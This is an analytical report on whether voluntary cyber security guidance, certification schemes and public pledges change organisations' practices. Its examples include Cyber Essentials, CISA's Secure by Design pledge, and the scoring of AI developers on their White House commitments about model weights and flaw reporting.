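The best-known result in these audits comes from 146 water utilities, which the EPA assessed once and then followed up with twice. At the first assessment, the utilities reported carrying out 38% of the security measures the EPA recommended, which it had based on the framework. By the second follow-up they reported 50%, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). That is a rise of 12 percentage points, or 32% of the starting level.

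All 146 had asked for the assessment, out of 264 that were eligible. Suppose the other 118 also started at 38% and made no progress. The average for the whole group would then have reached

(146 × 50 + 118 × 38) ÷ 264 = 44.6%,

a rise of less than seven points. The other utilities may have improved on their own, of course, but in that case some of the 146 would probably have improved without the programme too. The EPA had no comparison group that could settle the matter.

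Besides a document, the EPA's programme gave the utilities technical assistance and an action plan, and followed up twice on their progress. This is more like the specific requests that worked on German website owners than like publishing a framework. Some of the increase may also reflect staff learning what the questions meant. The figure describes change at the level of built practice, but only as the utilities reported it.

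The 2020 audit made ten recommendations, nine of which asked the lead agencies to collect and report improvements from using the framework. GAO has since closed eight of the ten as implemented, based on evidence that varied widely.

| Sector | What the lead agency found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Utilities went from 38% to 50% of recommended activities | They had asked for help |
| Defence | Practices improved by 42% on average | Covers firms that took the assessment more than once, in a sector with binding contract rules |
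| Hospitals | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of the framework | One survey, so it doesn't measure change |
| Transport | Users said the framework was valuable | Measures opinion |
| Sectors led by Homeland Security | Fewer flaws that attackers were known to exploit | Covers organisations that had signed up for scans |
| Food and agriculture | Unknown | Companies had little information and were unwilling to share it |

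GAO can close a recommendation even if the agency hasn't found an improvement. The Agriculture Department concluded in January 2025 that it could not tell whether the framework had helped, and GAO closed the recommendation because the department had tried to find out. Two recommendations remain open. By June 2026 the Energy Department had not documented its efforts, and in February 2026 the Treasury still could not identify any steps it had taken to measure improvements.

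GAO's interviews for its 2020 audit were more favourable. All 12 organisations used the framework at least partly and reported benefits, such as identifying risks they had missed. Twelve organisations can't represent 16 sectors, but their answers suggest the framework might help by giving security teams a common list to work through. GAO's 2018 audit recorded obstacles to using the framework, including a lack of money or skills, more urgent work, and existing regulations.

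### Certificates in Britain

Uptake of Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is easier to count because participants receive a certificate. The scheme covers firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. A company assesses itself for the basic certificate, which therefore records what the company says about its practice. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor also tests the company's systems, so the certificate is evidence of what the company has put in place. Both certificates expire after 12 months, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024).

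The Cyber Essentials scheme began in June 2014 and was issuing more than 15,000 certificates a year by 2019, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a record 61,430 certificates for July 2025 to June 2026, 20% more than the year before. This total includes 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates. Every Plus holder must first obtain the basic certificate, so 46,245 is the better measure of participation. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, so only about 12,000 went to newcomers.

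*Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), by the security vendor CyberSmart, compares the number of Cyber Essentials certificates with the number of British employers. The ratio is about 52% for large employers, 24% for medium-sized ones, 7.4% for small ones and 1.4% for those with fewer than ten staff.

In the government's own survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 5% of businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials. That would be about 71,000 firms, based on the survey's figure of about 612,000 for 43% of businesses, and is well above the number of certificates issued in a year to organisations of every kind. Some respondents were probably mistaken, or meant that they followed the rules without holding a certificate. For large businesses, the survey figure is lower than CyberSmart's (35% against 52%), perhaps because some large groups hold several certificates.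 The survey's estimate for large businesses is also less precise because it reached only 155 of them.

### Why companies get certified

Some suppliers get a Cyber Essentials certificate because a government contract requires it, not because they are following advice. Soon after the scheme's launch, the government began to require a certificate for certain contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. The current procurement rules, in the UK government's *PPN 014 Cyber essentials scheme*, apply to central government departments, their agencies and NHS bodies.

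It is unclear how many suppliers get certified because a customer requires it. Muncaster reports that, according to the government, none of the past year's applicants sought a Cyber Essentials certificate because a customer had asked for one. This is hard to believe, since one small technology firm told interviewers for DSIT's Breaches Survey that it was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it". A large property company had made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for new suppliers. In the same survey, 26% of large businesses said they required Cyber Essentials of their suppliers, up from 10% a year earlier. The government hopes to raise that share through its voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signers promise to require certificates throughout their supply chains.

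Insurance is another motive. A charity told the interviewers that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least the basic certificate. Another, in education, had never found the standard very useful but was considering Plus to get cheaper insurance. Other organisations valued the preparation itself. One medium-sized business thought that preparing for Plus revealed gaps it would otherwise have missed.

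The government's main evidence that certification improves security is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Much of that gap could be a selection effect if a certificate is a sign that an organisation takes security seriously, as the charity that worried about premiums suggested. A fairer test would follow suppliers that got certified only when a contract first required it, and compare the change in their claims with the change at similar firms that had no such contract.

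### From hearing of guidance to acting on it

The Breaches Survey is the most useful source on how British businesses respond to official advice, because its researchers choose businesses at random and don't rely on volunteers from a government mailing list. They surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and held 44 longer interviews with businesses, charities and schools or colleges. (The department in charge has changed since: according to DCMS's *Cyber security breaches survey*, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over DSIT's cyber security policy work in July 2026.)

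The survey has figures for several levels of change:

| Level | What the business reported | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Has heard of Cyber Essentials | 17% | 64% |
| Written policy | Has a formal policy on cyber risks | 36% | 89% |
| Built practice | Has controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 70% |
| Security outcome | Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 69% |

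Twenty-four percent of businesses had all five controls that Cyber Essentials recommends, but only 17% had heard of the scheme. At least 7% of businesses therefore had the controls without knowing about the scheme, perhaps because an IT supplier had set them up. Counting every business with the controls as a success for the scheme would wrongly include at least this 7%.

The share with all five controls has fallen from 29% in 2020/2021, while the number of certificates has grown. The decline doesn't show that certification is useless, because certificates cover only about 3% of employers, too few to change the national figure much. But record certificate numbers are poor evidence of better security across the economy.

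The bottom row is no better as a measure of success. Large businesses have more controls but also report more attacks, because they attract more attacks and are better at noticing them.

Reported awareness depends heavily on how the interviewer asks. Without prompting, 1% of businesses named the NCSC as a source of information, but 58% recognised at least one government initiative when interviewers read out a list. That share was 38% a year earlier, but the new list had two extra initiatives, which would have raised the figure even if businesses knew no more than before.

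DSIT published the Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025 for companies that develop or sell software. Within months, 22% of businesses said they had heard of it, as did 21% of those with fewer than ten staff. A smaller share had heard of Cyber Essentials, which had existed for 11 years. Some respondents probably didn't know the code but thought its name sounded familiar. Researchers could estimate how many by including an invented code in the survey.

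Of the 58% of businesses that recognised an initiative, 38% said they had made at least one change in response (about 22% of all businesses), and 46% said they had done nothing. A smaller share, 23% (about 13% of all businesses), reported technical changes such as new firewall settings.

These figures rely on respondents' own explanations of their behaviour, given shortly after an interviewer had read out the names of government schemes. A business that replaced its firewall for other reasons could easily credit the guidance. If accurate, even 13% would be a good result for a few leaflets and websites.

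In the longer interviews, businesses of all sizes also cited news of large attacks, especially on retailers, as an influence, and one manager said a "building cadence of catastrophic stories" had made the board more cautious. Small firms often left decisions to their IT provider. Some found official guidance too complicated and wanted a simple list of steps. If these firms are typical, agencies may reach more of them by persuading their IT providers.

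### Businesses that use AI

Two government surveys have asked businesses whether they have security practices specifically for AI. The earlier one, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewed 350 businesses in January and February 2024, a year before the UK code. Of these, 239 were using AI and 111 planned to. The Breaches Survey asked a similar question of the 31% of businesses in its sample that were using, adopting or considering AI.

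| Survey and group | Has AI security practices | Plans to have them | Has none and no plans | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, current users | 40% | not asked | 47% (with or without plans) | 13% |
| Early 2024, planned users | | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Late 2025, current and possible users | 24% | 38% within a year | 31% | about 7% |

The 2024 figure of 40% covers only businesses already using AI, whereas the 24% includes some still considering it, so the difference does not show that practice got worse after DSIT published the code. The 2024 sample also contained too many large and security-conscious companies to represent British business. For example, 29% of its respondents said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, compared with 5% in the previous year's Breaches Survey. Only 3% of the businesses the researchers called took part, though many others were ineligible because they had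 no plans to use AI.

The term "practices" may also overstate what businesses do. The 2024 survey asked businesses that had AI security practices, or intended to have them, to describe them. The practice they named most often was firewalls for AI (27%), while 29% didn't know what their practices were or would be. For that 29%, the survey is at best evidence of a written policy.

The surveys mostly describe AI customers rather than developers. In 2024, ChatGPT was the most common product among current users, most of whom had bought AI ready-made. The closest to developers in the sample were businesses that built their own systems, including roughly 20 that had developed machine learning in-house. DSIT found that businesses that developed AI in-house were no more or less likely than others to have AI security practices.

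The most relevant result for developers is that most of their customers named no security features they expected AI companies to build into their products. Of the businesses surveyed, 39% expected none in particular and 33% were unsure. Data protection and privacy was the most common request, but only 11% mentioned it. Most of these customers were therefore giving AI companies little reason to follow security guidance in early 2024. Large companies were more demanding, with 23% expecting data protection, and they may have more influence over what developers build.

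### Companies that sell AI security

A more recent study found much higher awareness of the UK code, but among companies with a commercial interest in it. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 companies that sell security services for AI, such as testing whether an attacker can manipulate a model. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, less than a year after the code came out. Of the 50 companies, 92% had heard of the code and 48% said they knew it in detail.

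These were answers to a direct question about the code. Earlier in the interview, before anyone had mentioned the code, researchers asked which guidelines companies referred to when creating or selling their services, and 50% named it. DSIT calls the earlier answers unprompted, which makes them better evidence than the 92%. Only 16% of companies said they referred to the code when dealing with clients.

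The 50 companies were a good response, nearly half of the 111 that DSIT had identified, but the sample probably overstates awareness in the industry because DSIT had advertised the survey in its own cyber security newsletter. The German password surveys have a similar weakness. DSIT also acknowledges that respondents may have wanted to give a government client favourable answers.

Companies that knew the code rated its likely influence on their own work at 6.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the most common score was 5. Many of those that gave high scores said their services already matched the code, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a company changed anything. DSIT says the codes act "less as a catalyst for change and more as a validation of existing approaches".

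The services on offer suggest the same. Most companies had a service mainly intended to help customers assess threats (78%) or test their systems (77%), both established lines of security work. But 27% offered nothing to help customers dispose of data and models. Disposal has its own phase in the UK code but not in the 2023 Guidelines, so if the code were already creating new business, it would likely show up here. More companies may offer disposal services as more AI systems reach the end of their lives, and some customers may not need a supplier for this.

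The researchers also asked what, apart from money, would encourage the companies to offer more AI security services. About 70% chose a substantial increase in demand from clients, and 51% chose legislation. The second figure is limited evidence for binding rules, because these companies would profit from a law that made developers buy security services, and because the question didn't ask whether developers would become more secure.

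DSIT concludes that awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement should now target technology producers and their customers. Companies that sell security have good commercial reasons to read a new security code. An AI developer that builds its own defences may never deal with these companies, so the 92% figure is very weak evidence about frontier developers.

### What to ask AI engineers

Interviews with engineers could give a better idea of what developers would have done without the guidance than another count of who has heard of the code. Interviewers would do best to start with one measure whose adoption can be dated, such as publishing cryptographic hashes with a model. They could ask when the team began doing this, who proposed it, what the team had done before and what nearly stopped them. To avoid suggesting the answer, they would mention the guidance only at the end, as DSIT's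 researchers did with security vendors.

The release history would then be a check on the engineer's memory, since the UK code can't be the reason for hashes that predate it. If the hashes first appeared in March 2025 and the internal request quoted the code's wording, that would be strong evidence that the code influenced the developer.

Even careful interviews would be biased. Engineers may prefer to credit their own judgement, while a policy team that deals with the government may prefer to credit the guidance. It would help to interview both, along with the person who approved the budget. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle at frontier developers, which have good reason not to explain how they protect model weights. Interviewers might learn more there about measures the developer has already made public.

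## Public pledges and the progress reports of those who signed

Outsiders can later check whether a company kept a public pledge, whereas survey answers are usually anonymous. On 8 May 2024 CISA launched a pledge for makers of business software. It is based on the principle of secure by design, which means that the maker builds security into a product so that customers don't have to add it. Signers promised to show progress within a year. Several large signers have since published detailed reports, but much of the progress they describe began before the pledge.

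### Seven goals, with the proof left to the company

Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a company promises a "good-faith effort" towards seven goals over one year.

| Goal | One way to show progress |
|---|---|
| More customers use multi-factor login | Publish the share who use it |
| Fewer products have a default password | Publish the number that still do |
| Fewer flaws of one or more whole types | Publish a plan for moving to safer programming languages |
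| Customers install more security updates | Publish the share of users on each version |
| Outsiders can report flaws | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy |
| Public records of flaws are complete and prompt | Name the type of mistake behind each flaw |
| Customers can find evidence of break-ins | Publish a policy on keeping logs |

Each company chooses how to show its progress on the pledge's goals. For multi-factor login, it can publish adoption figures, write a blog post, or take part in discussions about future login standards. A company that already meets a goal can simply describe what it does. CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify companies' claims.

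Signers liked this flexibility. The security chief of Fortinet, which sells firewalls, said in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* that the goals were realistic for small firms and still left the largest ones room to improve. But the flexibility makes the reports hard to compare, because companies can choose different measures and leave out any they did badly on.

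The goal on disclosure policy is the strictest. The company has to publish the policy within the year, allow the public to test its products, and promise not to sue people who follow it in good faith. An outsider can check all of this in a few minutes.

### Who signed, and who reported

CISA announced 68 signers when it launched the Secure by Design pledge. Six months later there were 248, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 in September 2025. The latest figure, 367 in June 2026, comes from Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security assessments.

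Far fewer companies have published a progress report than have signed CISA's pledge. In October 2024 Jack Cable, who helped lead the pledge there, told The Record that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete progress. No report was overdue then, because even the founding signers had until May 2025. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. Even if all ten were among the 68 founding signers, they would make up only 15% of that group.

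CISA's page left out Google, which had published a long report in 2024, as well as Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta, which Bugcrowd singles out for sharing their progress. Adding these four would raise the figure to at most 21% of the founders, though CISA and Bugcrowd may both have missed others.

These gaps matter because CISA had decided not to remove companies that broke their pledge. Cable expected the page to expose them instead, since anyone could see who had published nothing. But the page is incomplete, so a company's absence from it is very weak evidence that the company published nothing.

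The founding signatories included AI developers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and IBM, as well as Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The 267 signatories did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral or Nvidia, although several of them had made separate promises to the White House in 2023. Signing would have committed them to little specific to AI. All seven goals concern the products a company sells, so a frontier developer could meet every one and still protect its model weights badly.

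### What the large signers changed

The largest number in the early reports comes from AWS. Its security chief, Chris Betz, told The Record that nearly 700,000 customers had started using multi-factor login since April 2024. AWS began requiring it for administrator accounts that July, which probably explains part of the increase. The count starts before the pledge, and Betz didn't give the total number of customers, so the share that switched is unknown. Betz also said AWS was already "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed.

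Fortinet had met several of the pledge's goals before it signed. It had removed default passwords, published a disclosure policy and begun naming the type of mistake behind each flaw. After signing, it turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and began to require multi-factor login for its cloud services. The pledge could have caused these changes. Fortinet said that turning on automatic updates had "measurably increased" their installation, but it gave no figure.

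Microsoft's work also began before the pledge. Its one-year report presents its progress as part of its Secure Future Initiative, which it announced in November 2023. Five days before CISA launched the pledge, Microsoft expanded that initiative in *Security above all else* and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. It cited an attack by the hacking group Midnight Blizzard and recommendations from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents. The panel couldn't order Microsoft to do anything, so this is some evidence that advice can work. But the panel had investigated a break-in at Microsoft itself, which puts far more pressure on a company than a general pledge does.

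Microsoft's report includes some before-and-after figures. For example, a new way of installing updates cut the restarts Windows 11 needs from 12 a year to four. The report also states that almost half of the people who contribute code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had multi-factor login. GitHub had been promoting it for at least a year before the pledge.

Okta, which sells login software, gave a clearer indication that signing had an effect. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told The Record that the pledge had led the company to find "exceptions and edge cases" in its default settings, which it intended to fix. At the time, 91% of administrators used multi-factor login, and Okta wanted to reach 100% for its main workforce product. Okta may not have looked for this small gap without the pledge.

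The most informative reports come from Sophos, a security company that turned the seven goals into specific promises, some with dates. *Sophos' Secure by Design 2025 Progress* (McKerchar, 2025) reviews each promise. Sophos had promised to support passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or a device instead of a password. It introduced them in late 2024, and by July 2025 they accounted for more than 20% of logins to its management service. Because Sophos already required multi-factor login, passkeys improved logins that were already well protected.

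Sophos also missed deadlines. It had promised to let customers schedule automatic firewall updates by September 2025, but *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026) gives a release date of August 2026, 11 months late. Sophos postponed a log-export feature after buying another company, Secureworks. It evidently didn't put the pledge ahead of other business. Still, Sophos was reporting on the pledge two years after signing, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had signed only for publicity.

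The 2026 report also shows how a company can meet a goal and still leave a weakness. Sophos enforced multi-factor login on its firewalls, but accounts that nobody had used yet had no second factor. An attacker who guessed the password to one of these accounts could register their own phone as the second factor. Sophos discovered this after attackers tried to guess passwords on its customers' firewalls, and it now sends the registration code by email.

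The same report has unusually direct evidence about the effect of guidance. In 2024 the NCSC and its international partners published advice on the evidence that network devices should keep for investigators. Sophos compared its firewall with the advice section by section, sent the results to the NCSC, and listed where the product fell short. The biggest gap was that investigators could not remotely copy a device's stored data, and Sophos promised to build a tool for this. The tool was still at the design stage in July 2026, so the guidance had changed the company's plans but not yet its product. Sophos might have built something similar anyway, but it says the work is meant to close the gaps between its product and the NCSC's advice.

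### Google's move to memory-safe languages

Google wrote in its report on the pledge that it was focusing on what it had "already accomplished over the past two decades". It had offered multi-factor login since 2010, and in 2013 it had started to eliminate SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers slip commands into a database. Google also reported that memory safety flaws fell from 76% of all flaws in Android in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

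A programming mistake in C or C++ can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can use this to take control. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust automatically prevent most of these mistakes. Google (2022) reports that memory flaws made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used in the preceding years. Reducing memory flaws therefore comes close to improving a security outcome.

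The timing rules out the pledge as the original cause of Android's move to memory-safe languages. According to Google (2024), the Android team began to favour them for new code around 2019, because memory flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Google's *Integrating Rust Into the Android Open Source Project* (2021) also dates the work on Rust to 2019. The NSA advised using such languages in late 2022, and shortly afterwards Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) described Google's results as support for that advice.

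| Year | Memory flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws | Official advice that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | NSA advice, late in the year |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | CISA's pledge, in May |

By the end of 2022, the share had already fallen by 40 of the 52 percentage points. Its decline did not speed up after the agencies became involved: it fell by about 22% a year before 2022 and 18% a year afterwards. The number of flaws did fall faster after 2022, by about 35% a year compared with 27% before. However, Google projected the 2024 number from the first nine months, and most of the period after 2022 came before the pledge.

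The decline was also likely to continue even if Google made no new decisions. Most flaws are in new code, because programmers gradually find and fix those in older code. Google estimates that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Once most new code was safe, the flaws left in the old code dwindled even though nobody rewrote it. Google could have signed a pledge in almost any of these years and reported good progress 12 months later.

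Switching to Rust also saved Google work. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and that the team rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. By then, memory flaws had fallen below 20% of the total. Google describes the savings as a surprise, so they can't have been its original motive, but they give it a reason to keep using Rust regardless of what the agencies advise.

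These are Google's own figures for its product, and better testing tools may have contributed to the decline. Even so, there is good evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory flaws. Google had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines.

Advice about memory safety may matter more for companies that started later than Google. Microsoft says it is committed to using Rust for new products, but its report on the pledge doesn't include a figure for memory flaws. Google's results probably also helped the agencies make their case.

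### The best case for the pledge

The pledge is more likely to have affected multi-factor login in cloud services. AWS began to require it for administrators in July 2024, and Microsoft did the same for the control panels of its main cloud services that October. Google planned to require it for Google Cloud users during 2025, and Snowflake, which stores companies' data, said it would block logins that used only a password by November 2025. All four companies had signed the pledge.

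The pledge may have made this step easier. A cloud company that makes logging in harder risks annoying its customers, but the risk is smaller if its rivals do the same. Cable also described monthly meetings, usually with about 150 people, at which two or so companies explained how they had made progress. Engineers could have learned at these meetings how other companies had introduced the requirement.

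But the same attacks threatened all four companies, and changes on this scale take months to prepare. AWS had probably started work before the launch, since it made its change only two months later. If similar cloud companies that never signed introduced the requirement just as quickly, the pledge probably made little difference.

Neither Cable's assessment nor the companies' reports compare signers with non-signers. Counting the disclosed flaws in each group's products would be misleading, because the pledge encourages companies to disclose more of them. CISA warns that the number may rise at first as a company improves. Companies whose products attackers often target may also have had more reason to sign, just as heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care.

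A better study would use measures that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has a disclosure policy or names the type of mistake behind each flaw. It could also count how many of each company's flaws enter CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The study could compare the founding signatories with companies that signed in 2026, since both groups were willing to sign. If the pledge worked, the founders should have improved faster than the later signatories between 2024 and 2026, when only the founders had signed.

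### CISA's verdict and the loss of its staff

Cable said in late 2024 that the pledge had "exceeded expectations" and was helping companies make small improvements faster. Cable was judging the companies that had reported, which were probably among the most successful. Bugcrowd complained that many other signers had yet to share any tangible progress. It warned that the pledge could become a "checkbox exercise" and suggested that purchasing standards or regulation might be necessary. Bugcrowd had signed the pledge itself and sells disclosure programmes, so it would profit from stricter rules, but the small number of reports supports its complaint.

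Cable said CISA would check progress more thoroughly by asking a civil-society organisation for an independent view and publishing its own data on disclosure policies and flaw records. In April 2025, the two officials who led the wider Secure by Design campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the agency. They had accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

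TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reports that companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign. This is indirect evidence that the campaign had some effect, since companies have little reason to lobby against advice that places no burden on them.

CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop in 2025 that the agency's methods would "evolve" but that it remained committed to its Secure by Design principles. In September 2026, CISA was still urging software makers to eliminate whole types of flaw, according to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026). But it has fewer people to follow up on promises. In October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from major staff cuts. Lord and Zabierek have since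 started their own software safety organisation, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

If Bright Defense's count is right, about 100 companies joined the list between September 2025 and June 2026, after both leaders had left. Companies may value a place on the list even when nobody is pressing them for results. Bright Defense advises buyers to ask signers what they have changed since joining, which would make it riskier to sign without following through.

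### Britain's pledge and the influence of contracts

Britain launched its Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026. Signers promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, to register for a free NCSC service that warns of suspicious activity on their networks, and to take a risk-based approach to requiring Cyber Essentials certificates from their suppliers. The pledge covers how companies protect themselves and choose suppliers, whereas CISA's pledge covers the products they sell.

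Eight months before the launch of the Cyber Resilience Pledge, ministers wrote to the chair and chief executive of every company in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. The government also invited its strategic suppliers, which deliver critical services to the state, to sign as part of a separate charter. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* and ITPro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* report the results.

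| Group | Companies approached | Signed at launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350 companies | 350 | Fewer than 15 | 4% at most |
| Strategic suppliers | 39 | 20 | 51% |

An obvious explanation is that the government has more influence over companies when it can award them contracts than when a minister writes to them. That would fit the reasons some firms give for getting a Cyber Essentials certificate. But the effect of contracts is probably smaller than the difference in the table, because the two groups differ in other ways. Strategic suppliers deal with officials regularly, and many probably meet government security requirements already, so signing takes little extra work. The FTSE 350 also includes investment trusts, which have few staff or computer systems of their own.

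Large companies may also have declined to sign because the pledge offered them nothing new. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told The Record that most FTSE 350 companies probably meet an equivalent standard already, often through certificates that cover many more controls. A low number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Companies may also have had little time to decide, since the government announced the scheme only in May, according to ITPro.

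It isn't clear that suppliers had anything to lose by refusing to sign. DSIT didn't answer The Record's question about whether signing would affect contracts. Suppliers may have worried about this anyway, but many can't have thought their business depended on signing, because 19 of the 39 had not signed. If contracts were the main reason for signing, suppliers with a large contract due for renewal should have been more likely to sign than those whose contracts had years left.

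Other signers had different motives. Marks & Spencer signed the year after a cyberattack cost it hundreds of millions of pounds. Some small security consultancies also signed, and for them the pledge is close to an advertisement for their services.

Fear of regulation doesn't seem to have persuaded many large companies to sign. MacColl suggested that a poor response could give the government grounds to regulate, which should have encouraged companies that wanted to avoid new rules to sign. But the cyber security bill then before Parliament was not expected to take effect until 2028, and each company could reasonably assume that its signature would make no difference.

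## AI developers scored on what they disclose

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023 deal more directly with AI than CISA's Secure by Design pledge does. Two of the eight commitments, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, overlap with the security agencies' advice. Researchers have since scored the companies on the commitments, mostly by reading what they publish. These scores measure the companies' written policies, and can be higher or lower than how they build systems would justify.

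### How the White House promises became a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. Seven had agreed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and nothing if the documents fell short or the researchers couldn't find any. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

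The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, so the results are a baseline and don't describe the companies today. The average score was 53.3%, though summaries of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored four points (13.3%).

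Small differences between companies, such as the three points between OpenAI and Microsoft, mean little. Two of the researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people awarding points at random in 53% of cases would agree about half the time. The team settled the disagreements by discussion, but many of the commitments are so vague that another team could have reached different scores.

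The average also mixes promises of very different difficulty.

| Promise | Average score | How companies earned or missed the points |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% | Membership of a consortium run by a US government institute was enough |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92.2% | Many companies that make neither got full marks |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies got no points |
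| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies got no points |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had suitable agreements |

Every company also got the point for reporting what its models can do, which helps to sell them.

### Whether the promises made the difference

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap between the groups a selection effect rather than a success of the commitments.

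The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how many points the companies would have earned without promising anything. Using dated web archives of company pages and the study's published evidence for every score, someone could score the same companies as of June 2023, along with a few that never signed. That would allow a difference-in-differences estimate. Archives miss some pages, which would make the early scores too low and exaggerate the improvement, but the same problem would affect companies that didn't sign.

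### Silence about model weights

Developers averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the lowest average of the eight commitments. Together they scored eight of a possible 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and Google and Amazon got one each. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

Companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. They had also promised to protect the weights, not to publish how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Some of the zeros have other explanations too. Several of the 16 companies largely don't develop their own models. The promise also covered only unreleased weights, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its leading models at the time.

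A made-up example shows how much an outsider can infer from silence. Suppose half of all developers protect their weights well. Of these, 40% publish enough to earn a point, compared with 10% of the others. The chance that a silent company protects its weights well is then

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%,

down from 50% before anyone looked. For a company that does publish, the chance rises to 80%. So on these assumptions a zero is weak evidence of bad security, while a point is fairly good evidence of sound security. If careless companies found it easier to publish reassuring documents, the point would be worth less.

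Secrecy doesn't justify complete silence, however. At least one company met each of the three indicators, and a company can disclose that it watches for insider threats without explaining how. It could also state which attackers it means to keep out. RAND, a US research institute, proposed a scale for this in a 2024 report on securing model weights. The scale has five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
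|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

If one developer claims level 2 and another claims level 4, buyers and officials can see a difference, while a thief learns little that would help. The 2023 Guidelines' general goal of protecting the model would not reveal that difference. The claims could still be false, so someone with access to each developer's systems would have to test them.

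### Reporting channels, where secrecy is no excuse

Outsiders can't use a channel for reporting flaws if they can't find it, so a lack of public evidence here is much closer to evidence that the company has done nothing. The 16 companies earned only 11 of the 32 points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

In February 2024 a researcher tested the channels by sending trial reports to 15 companies that had made the commitments. The test covered ordinary security flaws and flaws in the models themselves, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards. Google and Nvidia got the full 20 points. Microsoft got 18, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. The average was about 11, with Google DeepMind scored separately from Google.

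A company could have scored 17 points, enough for the top five, by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it. Most scored lower, and expense can't explain why. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies knew how to publish an address when they wanted to be contacted. They handled reports of ordinary security flaws better than reports of flaws in models, perhaps because their security teams had been receiving the ordinary kind for years. One person ran this test once, and a lost message could have lowered a company's score by several points.

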